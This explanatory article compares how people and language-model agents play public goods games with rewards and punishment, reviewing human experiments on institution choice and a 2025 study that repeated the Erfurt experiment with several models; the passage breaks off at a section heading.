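# Cooperation by people and by AI agents in public goods experiments: similar outcomes, different strategies

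## The public goods game and how a language model plays it

A public good is something that everyone in a group can use whether or not they helped pay for it, such as a street lamp or a flood wall. Economists use the public goods game to study how people pay for such things. In this laboratory experiment, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing. Researchers have run the game with people for decades, and more recently have begun to run it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the results with those from people.

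In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that people had played in a 2006 experiment. Some of the models contributed about as much as the people had, but they mostly rewarded one another, whereas the people had mostly punished one another. How much that difference matters depends on what rewards and punishments do in the game, which can largely be worked out with arithmetic.

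### One round of the game

Each player begins the round with an endowment of e tokens, usually 20, contributes some number c of them and keeps the rest. The experimenter adds up all the contributions to get a total C, multiplies C by a factor α and divides the result by the number of players, N. A player's payoff is

payoff = (e − c) + α × C / N

The multiplier α has to be between 1 and N. Since it is greater than 1, each token put into the pool becomes more than one token, and the group earns the most when everybody contributes everything. But a contributor gets back only α/N of a token for each token contributed, which is less than one because α is smaller than N. Economists call α/N the marginal per-capita return.

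Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven players 20 tokens each and used a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven play in the same group, a player gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a token for each one contributed. The contributor loses about 0.77 of a token, and the other six gain about 1.37 tokens in total.

If all seven players contribute their 20 tokens, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and each share is 27.43. The player who contributed nothing also kept 20 tokens, and so ends up with 47.43. If only one player contributes, that player gets back 4.57 tokens for the 20 given up, while the others end up with 24.57 each. In both cases, contributing 20 tokens instead of none leaves the player with 15.43 fewer tokens. A player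 who cares only about his or her own tokens in that round should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. If all seven reason this way, each ends up with 20 tokens, although 32 were available. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only his or her own choice.

A free-rider is a player who contributes little or nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count anyone who gives 5 tokens or fewer out of 20 as a free-rider, and anyone who gives 15 or more as a high contributor. A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more. The payoff formula for a single round gives no reason to do this, since contributing costs 15.43 no matter what the others give. A conditional cooperator must be responding to something else, perhaps fairness or the hope of keeping the others generous in later rounds.

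That hope makes sense only while there are later rounds. If everybody knows which round is the last, a selfish player has no reason to contribute in it. Contributing in the round before can't change that, so a selfish player has no reason to contribute there either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tried to prevent this in their repeated game by not telling the models in advance that the game would repeat or how many times.

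In the experiments on institution choice, players also decide at the start of every round which of two groups to join, and each group has its own pool. The return on a token then falls as more players join the group. It is 0.8 in a group of two and 0.13 in a group of twelve. A player alone in a group would get back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed and would face no dilemma. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) reran the 2006 experiment with people and followed its rule that a lone member receives the usual endowments and makes no decisions.

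### Rewards, punishments and who pays for them

In one of the two groups, the sanctioning institution, members can pay to reward or punish one another after seeing the contributions. The other group, the sanction-free institution, plays the same game without that stage. Players receive another 20 tokens for the sanctioning stage and keep whatever they do not spend. If nobody spends anything on sanctions, each player earns 32 + 20 = 52 tokens in the round when everyone contributes fully and 20 + 20 = 40 when nobody contributes.

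In the human experiment, members of both institutions receive the second 20 tokens, though only those in the sanctioning institution can use them on others. If only the sanctioning institution's members received them, joining it would bring a 20-token bonus, and its popularity would mean little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that members of the sanctioning institution receive these tokens, but the sample record in their prompts also shows a member of the sanction-free institution with 20 tokens in the second stage.

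A reward point costs the giver 1 token and adds 1 to the receiver's payoff, so the group's total stays the same. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, call this a zero-sum transfer. Seven full contributors earn 364 tokens between them, however many reward points they give. A punishment point costs the giver 1 token and takes 3 from the receiver, so the group loses 4.

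Rewards are not necessarily the cheaper way to keep people contributing. The holdout in the earlier example gains 15.43 tokens by giving nothing. Six punishment points, one from each of the other players, remove 18 tokens and wipe out that gain, at a total cost to the group of 24. To get the same effect with rewards, the others must give a contributor at least 16 more reward points than a free-rider. If all seven players contribute and receive 16 points each, 112 tokens change hands every round and nobody is richer. The threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone heeds it. Gürerk (2007), who co-authored the human experiment, says of it in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* that actual punishment becomes unnecessary once the threat is credible.

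The usual summary measure is the punish/reward ratio, the number of punishment points that players assign for each reward point. It counts only sanctions that somebody paid for. A group that contributes because its members fear punishment may assign hardly any punishment points, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish it from a group in which nobody would ever punish. The ratio also doesn't show who was punished. The rules allow players to punish anyone, including people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, and researchers call punishing such people antisocial punishment.

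Suppose the six points persuade the holdout to contribute 20 tokens in the next round. Everyone's share of the pool then rises by 4.57, a good return for a punisher who spent 1. But a player who left the punishing to others gets the same 4.57 and keeps the token, provided someone else supplied the missing point. Punishing therefore presents the same dilemma as contributing. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* and *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, two theoretical papers from 2014, both treat punishment as a further public good on which players can free-ride. The second paper notes that a player may cooperate and yet not punish.

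This is called the second-order free-rider problem. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) extends it to incentives of every kind, and the sums above confirm this for rewards. If everyone else in a group hands out 16 reward points, a player who accepts them and gives none comes out 16 tokens ahead.

Gürerk argues that letting people move to whichever institution pays better only shifts the problem of enforcement. Someone in that institution still has to bear the cost of punishing, and so earns less than the contributors who don't punish. A selfish player gains nothing by punishing in the final round, so the threat of punishment is empty then and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. The prediction for selfish players therefore stays at 40 tokens each, with or without sanctions.

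### A language model as a player

A language model takes in text and produces text. Researchers turn one into a player by writing a program that runs the game. The program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the history so far and a question, extracts the decision from the reply, calculates the payoffs and writes the next prompt. A model in this role is usually called an agent.

The prompt can be very short. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that describes a game with three other players, an endowment of $20 and a payoff equal to the money kept plus half of all contributions. The model is told to reply with only a whole number.

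The game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues lasts 15 rounds. In each round an agent answers up to three prompts: which institution to join, how much to contribute and, in the sanctioning institution, whom to reward or punish. Each reply must give the decision and the reasoning behind it in separate labelled fields. The agents cannot talk to one another. They see what the others chose, contributed and earned, but the program reshuffles the identifying numbers every round, so an agent cannot reward or punish a particular player for what that player did in earlier rounds. Lo Iacono and colleagues hid the identities of their human players in a similar way, by randomising the order in which the others appeared on the screen.

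Memory is a larger difference between agents and people. The model retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so anything it is to use must be in the prompt. In this experiment the prompt covers the previous five rounds and gives a running total of earnings, so by round seven it no longer includes the details of round one. A person who lost tokens to punishment in the first round may well remember it in the last. The prompt also includes the agent's own earlier justifications, which may make its play more consistent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) also gives agents a window of five rounds, but it treats written reasons as optional and counts only the structured decision as behaviour.

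The agents also play without money. Lo Iacono and colleagues paid their participants at each laboratory's usual rate, whereas an agent's tokens are numbers in a text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not tell the agents what to aim for. In their institution prompt, they do ask for deep reasoning about "the best strategy", but they don't specify for whom it should be best.

The training data of language models also includes text about these games. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, a close relative of the public goods game, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They labelled the two choices green and brown to make a model less likely to recognise the game and answer from its training data.

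A language model picks its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Researchers therefore repeat their games. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of each, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did five runs for most models and one for the two most expensive. The randomness also gives a group of agents some variety, but seven copies of one model differ only by chance and by what has happened to them in the game, whereas seven people also differ in temperament. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes agents as stochastic and people as heterogeneous, and compares whole distributions of choices for that reason.

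The return on contributions also varies between experiments. A higher return means a player loses less by contributing, so averages from different rows of the table below are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Players | Possible contribution | Return on own token | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo Iacono and colleagues (people) | 12, across two institutions | 0 to 20 tokens | 1.6 ÷ members of the institution | 30 |
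| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 7, across two institutions | 0 to 20 tokens | 1.6 ÷ members of the institution | 15 |
| Bin Tareaf | 4 | 0 to 20 points | 0.4 | 10 |
| Teo | 4 | 0 to 20 tokens | 0.4 | 10 |
| Li and Shirado | 4 | 0 or 100 points | 0.5 | 1 or 10 |

### Standard and reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Other models are called standard models here. The extra text takes time. In Li and Shirado's games, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took 25.89 seconds on average to respond, while OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o took 1.85 seconds.

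Li and Shirado compared standard and reasoning models from the same company, assuming that such models share much of their training data and methods, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. Their cleanest comparison is probably the one using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model with an extended thinking mode they could switch on or off. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four standard models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) against OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, the last at low, medium and high reasoning settings. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are old by current standards.

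The distinction between standard and reasoning models is less sharp than it sounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every agent for a justification, and the institution prompt puts the field for reasoning before the field for the choice, so a standard model also writes some reasoning before it chooses. Reasoning models differ in their training and in how much they work through before they begin their reply.

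An outcome match means that people and agents produce similar group-level results, such as the average contribution. A process match means that their individual decisions respond similarly to other players, incentives and sanctions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found an outcome match without a process match. Cooperation among their agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, but individual agents did not respond to their neighbours as people had.

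## How people contribute, choose institutions and enforce cooperation

### Play without sanctions

When people play the public goods game and cannot reward or punish one another, they usually begin by contributing about half of their endowment and then give less in later rounds. The standard explanation is that most groups contain both conditional cooperators and free-riders. The pattern does not fit a group made up only of selfish players, who would give nothing from the start, or only of unconditional altruists, who would have no reason to cut back.

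A small example shows how the mixture produces a decline even though nobody becomes more selfish. Suppose three members of a group of four each give 10 tokens in the first round, and in each later round give the average of what the other members gave in the round before. The fourth member always gives nothing. Each of the three sees the others give an average of 6.67 tokens in round one, so each gives 6.67 in round two. Each then gives 4.44 in round three and less than 2 by round five.

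In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) instead emphasize their finding that conditional cooperation is usually imperfect, because many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. Contributions in a group of such people fall even without a free-rider. If every member gives 80 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, contributions that begin at 10 tokens fall to 1.3 by round ten.

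Economists have also written conditional cooperation into a formula. In the theory of inequality aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a player's satisfaction with a round is

utility = own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages are taken over all the other players. α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. When everybody else is contributing more than this player, putting one more token in the pool costs the player 1, pays back the marginal per-capita return, and narrows the lead over each of the others by one token, which is worth β. The player therefore contributes if the return plus β is at least 1. This means β must be at least 0.6 in a group of four with a return of 0.4, and at least 0.87 in a group of twelve with a return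 of 0.13. Gürerk, who applied the theory to the institution-choice game, shows that with a multiplier of 1.6 and no sanctions, nobody contributes in any equilibrium if even one player's β is below the threshold.

A low average contribution late in the game is therefore weak evidence of selfishness, because some of the people giving 2 tokens in round ten would have given far more if the others in their group had been more generous.

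### What punishment changes

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had the same people play ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they could not. Some sessions began with punishment and others without it. Each group had four members with 20 tokens each, and the return on contributions was 0.4. Each punishment point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten.

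With those numbers, a free-rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, while contributing everything would earn 32. If each of the other three spends 1 token on a punishment point, the free-rider keeps 70 percent of the 44 tokens, or 30.8, which is less than contributing would have earned.

Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of people gave nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment, depending on the group, and in groups that kept the same members for all ten rounds, 82.5 percent of people gave their entire endowment in the final round. The same people took part in both conditions, so differences in people's characters cannot explain the gap.

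People might still have punished in order to improve their group's later behaviour. To test this, Fehr and Gächter ran some sessions in which 24 people were reshuffled into new groups of four every round, so that the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05 percent. People still punished, and did so more harshly the further someone fell below the group's standard. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. Free-riding provoked strong negative emotions in the people who had contributed, and a threat of punishment is more credible when the person making it is angry enough to pay to carry it out.

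Higher contributions may not make the group richer, because every punishment point destroys tokens. Fehr and Williams (2017), in *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation*, note that in the published version of this experiment, punishment cost on average as much as the group gained from the extra contributions. In some later experiments by other researchers, the cost exceeded the gain.

People punish cooperators as well as free-riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every group member, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In every city, people punished those who had contributed less than they had. In Boston, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens on someone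 who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than the punisher, and 2.74 on someone who had given 11 to 20 less. Cities differed only weakly in how severely people punished free-riders.

Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied greatly across the 16 cities. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham but common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, people punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free-riders. Revenge seems to be part of the reason. Across the sample, people who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, presumably because they guessed that high contributors had punished them.

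Average contributions with punishment ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. Contributions rose over the ten rounds in about half of the cities and stayed near their starting level in the others. *Anti-social Punishment*, an online summary of the study, lists the cities without a rise as Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less low contributors raised their contributions after receiving a punishment point (the correlation across the 16 cities was −0.87). A player who expects to be punished for contributing either a lot or a little has little reason to contribute more. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, though with 16 cities it is hard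 to separate these factors from other differences between countries.

### Choosing between two institutions

In all of these experiments the researchers decided whether people could punish, but Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people decide for themselves. Their experiment was published in *Science* in 2006, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later repeated it with language models. The participants were 84 students at the University of Erfurt, in seven groups of 12. At the start of each of the 30 rounds, every student chose between the sanctioning and the sanction-free institution.

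In the first round, 31 of the 84 participants (36.9 percent) chose the sanctioning institution. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the sanction-free institution. Almost half of them were high contributors, compared with 11 percent in the sanction-free institution, and 16 percent were free-riders, compared with 43 percent.

In the first round, members of the sanctioning institution earned 38.1 tokens on average, while people outside it earned 44.4. Without sanctions, the members' average contribution of 12.7 tokens would have left them with 47.6 tokens each, so sanctions reduced average earnings by about 9.5 tokens. Rewards leave the group's total unchanged and each punishment point lowers it by 4 tokens, so the loss corresponds to more than two punishment points per member. Sanctions reduced free-riders' earnings the most. Free-riders earned 30.2 tokens inside the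 institution and 49.7 outside.

Eleven people, 13.1 percent of the participants, did most to start this. They joined the sanctioning institution in round one, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish. Gürerk calls such people strong reciprocators, people who cooperate and punish those who do not, even when they cannot gain by it.

Copying the most successful players from round one meant free-riding in the sanction-free institution, and more people did this in round two. But free-riders depend on other people's contributions, and contributions there were collapsing, as they usually do. From round five on, a high contributor in the sanctioning institution earned more than a free-rider outside it, so even a selfish person had reason to move.

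People changed their behaviour abruptly when they switched institutions. Of those who switched into the sanctioning institution from one round to the next, 80.3 percent raised their contribution, and 27.1 percent went from giving nothing to giving all 20 tokens. Of those who switched out of it, 70.9 percent cut their contribution, and 17 percent went from giving 20 tokens to giving nothing.

Of the people who moved in, 62.9 percent used punishment immediately, even though nobody could punish a member for failing to do so. The wish to avoid punishment can therefore explain why newcomers contributed, but not why they punished others. Gürerk's explanation is that people conform to what members of the institution commonly do, even when it costs them something. Punishing also cost less over time, because more members shared the work and fewer gave cause for it. The gap in earnings between contributors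 who punished and contributors who did not narrowed to 1.3 percent over the last ten rounds.

By round 30, the sanctioning institution had 78 of the 84 participants (92.9 percent), who contributed an average of 19.4 tokens. The other six contributed nothing. Members were by then securing almost 96 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, which would have been impossible if they were still punishing one another heavily. Over all 30 rounds, contributions averaged 18.3 tokens inside the institution and 2.9 outside. Punishment made the early rounds expensive because members had to show that they would use it, but they seldom needed to afterwards.

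Over the whole experiment, members assigned 1.66 punishment points for every reward point, so rewards made up about 38 percent of all points assigned. Each punishment point removed three tokens and each reward point added one, so members took about five tokens from one another for each one they gave. The use of both fell over time, while the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. The ratio is imprecise because there were only seven groups. Its standard error is 0.60, and another seven groups from the same university might well have produced a ratio of 1.2 or 2.2.

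Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach also estimated that each punishment point a member received in one round was associated with a rise of 0.44 tokens in that member's contribution in the next. Each reward point was associated with a fall of 0.15 tokens, too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that people may take a reward as a sign that they gave more than others expected and can give less.

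Part of this difference may arise because the estimate doesn't account for how much members were already contributing. Most punishment went to low contributors, who had plenty of room to give more, and most rewards went to high contributors, who had little or none. Someone who already gives the maximum of 20 tokens can only give the same amount or less after a reward. Herrmann and colleagues avoided most of this problem by looking only at people who had contributed less than their group's average. In 15 of their 16 cities, those who were punished gave more in the next round, and in 11 the increase was statistically significant. Punishment therefore does seem to raise contributions, but it is much less certain that rewards lower them.

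### Initial reluctance and the 2023 replication

Almost two thirds of the Erfurt students avoided the sanctioning institution in round one. They may have disliked the idea of punishment, or they may just not have foreseen how well the institution would do. Gürerk tested the second possibility in the third chapter of his thesis. He used a version of the game in which students chose between an institution without sanctions and one that allowed punishment but not rewards. He gave 72 new students a round-by-round record of how earlier groups had fared in this version.

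In the first round, 54.2 percent of the students who had seen the record chose the punishment institution, compared with 31.2 percent of those who had not. In the informed groups, members of that institution began to earn more than outsiders after about 7 rounds on average, compared with about 15 in the uninformed groups. Informed students punished about as much as uninformed ones in the first round, but more mildly over the whole experiment. Much of the original reluctance to choose the institution therefore came from not knowing the outcome. However, the record showed that earlier participants did well by contributing and punishing, so students may also have guessed what the experimenter hoped to see.

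The reluctance was less general than the rest of the pattern. Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, with 12 groups of 12 people in each laboratory. They used the original software and instructions, translated where necessary, and registered their criteria for success before collecting data. In the final round, significantly more than half of the groups had to have a majority choosing the sanctioning institution, and at least 75 percent of all participants had to be in it. Contributions and earnings both had to be significantly higher inside the institution than outside it.

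| Laboratory | In sanctioning institution, round 1 | In sanctioning institution, round 30 | Contribution there, round 30 | Earnings there, round 30 | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna | 59.0% | 81.3% | 16.12 | 48.03 | yes |
| Nuremberg | 54.9% | 88.2% | 18.86 | 50.58 | yes |
| Oxford | 56.9% | 63.9% | 14.36 | 42.59 | no |
| Utrecht | 56.3% | 91.7% | 18.19 | 49.06 | yes |
| Valencia | 68.8% | 91.7% | 10.67 | 45.29 | yes |
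| Warsaw | 52.8% | 83.3% | 18.02 | 45.79 | no |
| Zurich | 60.4% | 96.5% | 19.76 | 50.07 | yes |

Five of the seven laboratories met every criterion. In each of the seven, more than half of the participants chose the sanctioning institution in the first round, whereas people had shunned it in Erfurt. The majority was statistically significant in Valencia and Zurich.

Members of the sanctioning institution again earned less than outsiders at first. In the first round, members earned between 33 and 36 tokens, depending on the city, while outsiders earned about 44. After round five, members earned more than outsiders in every laboratory except Valencia, where the advantage became clear only after round ten. In every laboratory, each punishment point was associated with a higher contribution in the next round, with the difference ranging from 0.31 tokens in Oxford to 0.64 in Valencia.

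In Oxford and Warsaw, contributions were significantly higher inside the sanctioning institution, but earnings were not, because of the losses from punishment. In the final round, members contributed 14.36 tokens in Oxford and 18.02 in Warsaw, and would have earned about 48.6 and 50.8 tokens if nobody had punished. They actually earned about 6 and 5 tokens less. In the other five cities, the corresponding loss was under 2 tokens. So people in Oxford and Warsaw were still punishing one another heavily in round 30, rather than relying on the threat of punishment, even though there was no later round for it to influence.

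Valencia met all the criteria even though contributions in the better institution averaged only 10.67 tokens, because people outside it contributed just 1.29. A comparison of the two institutions can therefore come out as expected even when cooperation in the better one is mediocre. In Zurich, the average was 19.76, very close to full contribution. Any single human average, including Erfurt's, is one point within this wide range.

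Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending their findings to places with other cultural traditions, and the results from Athens and Muscat show why. This may be less of a concern because they also cite a similarly designed experiment by Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi (2021) that produced the main pattern in Turkey. Istanbul was one of the cities where punishment had failed to raise contributions over time in fixed groups. Being able to leave may explain the difference, since people who want no part in punishment can go and those who stay are willing to accept it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly across cities.

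### Which kinds of punishment people accept

The 2006 experiment offered only one form of punishment, and people are selective when they have more options. Fehr and Williams gave groups of 9 to 12 people a choice among four institutions in each of 20 rounds. The first had no punishment. The second had ordinary peer punishment, in which each token spent took three from the target. The third added a step to peer punishment. Before contributing, each member privately said how many points everyone should contribute, and all members saw the average. In the fourth, members also stated this norm, but each round they elected one person who alone could punish, and they divided the cost equally.

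Almost nobody chose ordinary peer punishment, even at the beginning. People soon gathered in the two institutions with a stated norm, which achieved at least about 80 percent of the possible gains from round four onwards. In the version with an elected punisher, members earned substantially more than people without punishment from the first round, and antisocial punishment almost disappeared. Fehr and Williams cite earlier work in which stating a norm in the same way did not change contributions in groups that could not punish.

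The two successful institutions did well partly because the more cooperative people joined them first, set high norms and elected cooperative punishers. To separate this effect from that of the rules, Fehr and Williams assigned other people to institutions by copying the original participants' moves. Central punishment still led to high cooperation, but it took considerably longer.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, found another limit on what people accept. Their theory allowed for institutions that bind only some players while the rest free-ride, because those inside may still be better off than with no institution. In the experiment, people often formed institutions, and contributions and earnings rose, but they were unwilling to form one that let anybody free-ride. Both experiments suggest that people care about what an institution requires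 and whether it binds everyone, as well as whether it has sanctions.

### Rewards without punishment

In the 2006 experiment, members of the sanctioning institution could both reward and punish, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made the institution succeed. The second chapter of Gürerk's thesis tests them separately. In one treatment, eight groups of 12 chose between the sanction-free institution and one with punishment only. In the other, six groups of 12 chose between the sanction-free institution and one with rewards only. Each token spent on a reward added three to the receiver's payoff, compared with one in the 2006 experiment. As in that experiment, participants could not track any individual from one round to the next.

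| | Punishment only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it in round 1 | 31.2% | 76.4% |
| Contribution in round 1 | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| Average contribution, rounds 1 to 15 | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Average contribution, rounds 16 to 30 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| Contribution in round 30 | 20.0 | 7.0 |

People much preferred rewards at first and kept choosing them. In round 30, an average of 10.5 of each group's 12 members were still in the reward institution. But contributions there rose for a while and then fell, and by the end 60 percent of its members were free-riders. In the last round, 87 of the 88 people in the punishment institution contributed all 20 tokens, and the other contributed 19.

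With punishment alone, contributions averaged 18.7 tokens over the 30 rounds, about the same as the 18.3 tokens in the 2006 experiment, where people could both punish and reward. People in the 2006 experiment probably did not need rewards to keep contributions high.

Gürerk traces the decay to who received the rewards. Members who contributed more than average received 6.1 reward tokens per round, and those who contributed less received 0.7. This incentive was weaker than it looks, because the people giving rewards were mostly high contributors who mainly exchanged tokens with one another, and a free-rider lost nothing he or she already had. The incentive also depended on members continuing to give rewards, and fewer did so over time. In the first five rounds, 78.5 percent of members rewarded someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, compared with only 30.3 percent in the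 last five. In the punishment institution, about half of the members punished low contributors when there were any, and that share stayed fairly steady.

About half of the members punished in groups of every size from three upwards, which is hard to explain with the theory of inequality aversion. In that theory, people punish to narrow the gap between themselves and someone who is ahead. Each gap counts for less in the average as the group grows, so almost nobody should be willing to punish in groups of ten or more. Gürerk calculated that the chance of stable cooperation in an institution of ten members was close to zero, and assuming cheaper punishment or stronger inequality aversion barely changed the result. A dislike of unequal payoffs may be one reason people punish, but it cannot be the only one.

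Gürerk reports that groups in the punishment treatment achieved 67.2 percent of the possible gains in the second half of the experiment, against 17.7 percent in the reward treatment. These percentages make rewards look worse than they were. A player could gain at most 12 tokens over the baseline of 40 in the punishment treatment, but 52 in the reward treatment, because every reward token tripled. In tokens, people earned about 48 per round with punishment and about 49 with rewards. Rewards failed to sustain contributions, but using them did not make people poorer. Earnings rose over time under punishment and fell under rewards.

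The fourth chapter of the thesis tested rewards and punishments controlled by a single leader. Ten teams of six played three phases of ten rounds. A randomly chosen leader decided before each phase whether to have the power to reward or to punish, and received 20 extra tokens per round to spend on it or keep. Each token spent raised or lowered a teammate's payoff by three. Nine of the ten leaders chose rewards for the first phase, six for the second and four for the third.

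Disappointment seems to have driven leaders to switch from rewards to punishment. Of the four who switched after the first phase, three had contributed much more than their teammates. Across all seven such switches, average team contributions rose from 8.8 tokens in the last round before the switch to 12.8 in the first round after it, before anyone could have been punished. Starting a new phase doesn't seem to explain the increase, because contributions fell from 10.9 to 10.5 among teammates whose leaders chose rewards twice in a row. The threat alone was therefore probably enough to raise contributions. Leaders tended to earn more under punishment than under rewards, while their teammates earned less, despite the higher contributions.

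### When rewards do better

Other experiments had results more favorable to rewards. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, let groups vote on whether members could reward one another, punish one another or do neither. Groups typically voted for rewards, although punishment sustained higher contributions. Sefton and colleagues assigned the rules without a vote. They found that contributions and earnings were higher when members could both reward and punish, and that rewards alone had a much weaker effect. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, found that rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and left people with higher earnings.

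The price of a reward accounts for some of these differences. Two players who give each other 10 reward tokens gain nothing at one for one, but at one for three each pays 10 and receives 30. At this price, a group of full contributors who also pass on all their reward tokens would earn 92 tokens each per round, compared with 52 in the 2006 game. Players therefore have a good reason to vote for rewards or join an institution that offers them, whatever happens to the public good. But a favourable price is not enough to sustain contributions, which still fell in Gürerk's reward-only groups despite such a price.

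Players in those groups could not recognise one another from round to round. In the experiment by Rand, Dreber and colleagues, players kept the same identity throughout, so a player could reward a contributor and expect that person to return the favour later. Withholding a reward also worked like a punishment aimed at one person. When the screen reshuffles the players every round, those who give rewards cannot expect anyone in particular to return them, and players do better by collecting rewards without giving any. The share of Gürerk's participants who gave rewards fell from 78.5 to 30.3 percent, as one would expect if people gradually learned this.

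His team leaders fit the same explanation. Everyone could tell which decisions were the leader's, but teammates had no reward tokens of their own and could reward the leader only by contributing more to the pool everyone shared.

The explanation relies on comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. For instance, Rand, Dreber and colleagues used smaller groups, in which each contributor got back more of every token. A clean test would change only whether players could recognise one another. Still, the 2006 experiment combined hidden identities with one-for-one rewards, and both make giving rewards less attractive. Players gave 1.66 punishment points per reward point under those rules, and they might well have rewarded more under others.

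## The institution-choice experiment repeated with language models

In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same choice of institution that the Erfurt students had faced. Seven copies of one model played together for 15 rounds.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested nine model configurations, counting the three reasoning settings of o3-mini separately. They ran the game five times with seven of these, but only once each with o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini, because of the cost. One run cost $55.49 with o1-preview and 19 cents with GPT-4o-mini. They presented the study at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2025.

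In each run, seven agents make 15 contribution decisions each, for a total of 105. But the agents respond to one another, so each run is one independent observation, as each group of 12 students was in Erfurt. Most configurations therefore have five observations and two configurations have one, compared with seven in the human study.

### The results

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning institution | Punish/reward ratio | High contributors | Free-riders |
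|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | 86.1% | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.62% | 0.06 | 92.19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.86% | 0.50 | 83.43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.48% | 0.05 | 76.57% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.52% | 0.00 | 52.95% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.57 | 70.48% | 0.88 | 65.71% | 29.52% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 10.67% | 0% |
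| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 42.86% | 0.22 | 0% | 7.24% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.62% | 0.08 | 43.81% | 51.43% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.00% | 0.60 | 24.00% | 69.33% |

The models' figures are averages over all agents and all 15 rounds. The human figures are a mixture of different averages.

Llama-3.3-70B, a standard model from Meta, looks most like the human participants. It contributed 18.71 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people, and almost always chose the sanctioning institution. No agent in any of the standard models' groups gave 5 tokens or fewer. But Llama agents assigned about 17 reward points for each punishment point, whereas people assigned more punishment than reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarize this as "convergent outcomes achieved via divergent strategies". They ask whether the models understand deterrence or merely favor positive interactions, and suggest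 that this kind of cooperation may be less stable in the long run.

They also report that standard models earned more than reasoning models, and that greater use of the sanctioning institution generally went with higher earnings. Their figures support both claims only weakly. GPT-4o-mini is a standard model, but its agents earned 41.40 tokens per round, less than three of the five reasoning configurations. Agents running o3-mini at the medium setting chose the sanctioning institution every time but earned only 41.47. Across the nine configurations, the correlation between that choice and earnings is about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

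### Four patterns over time

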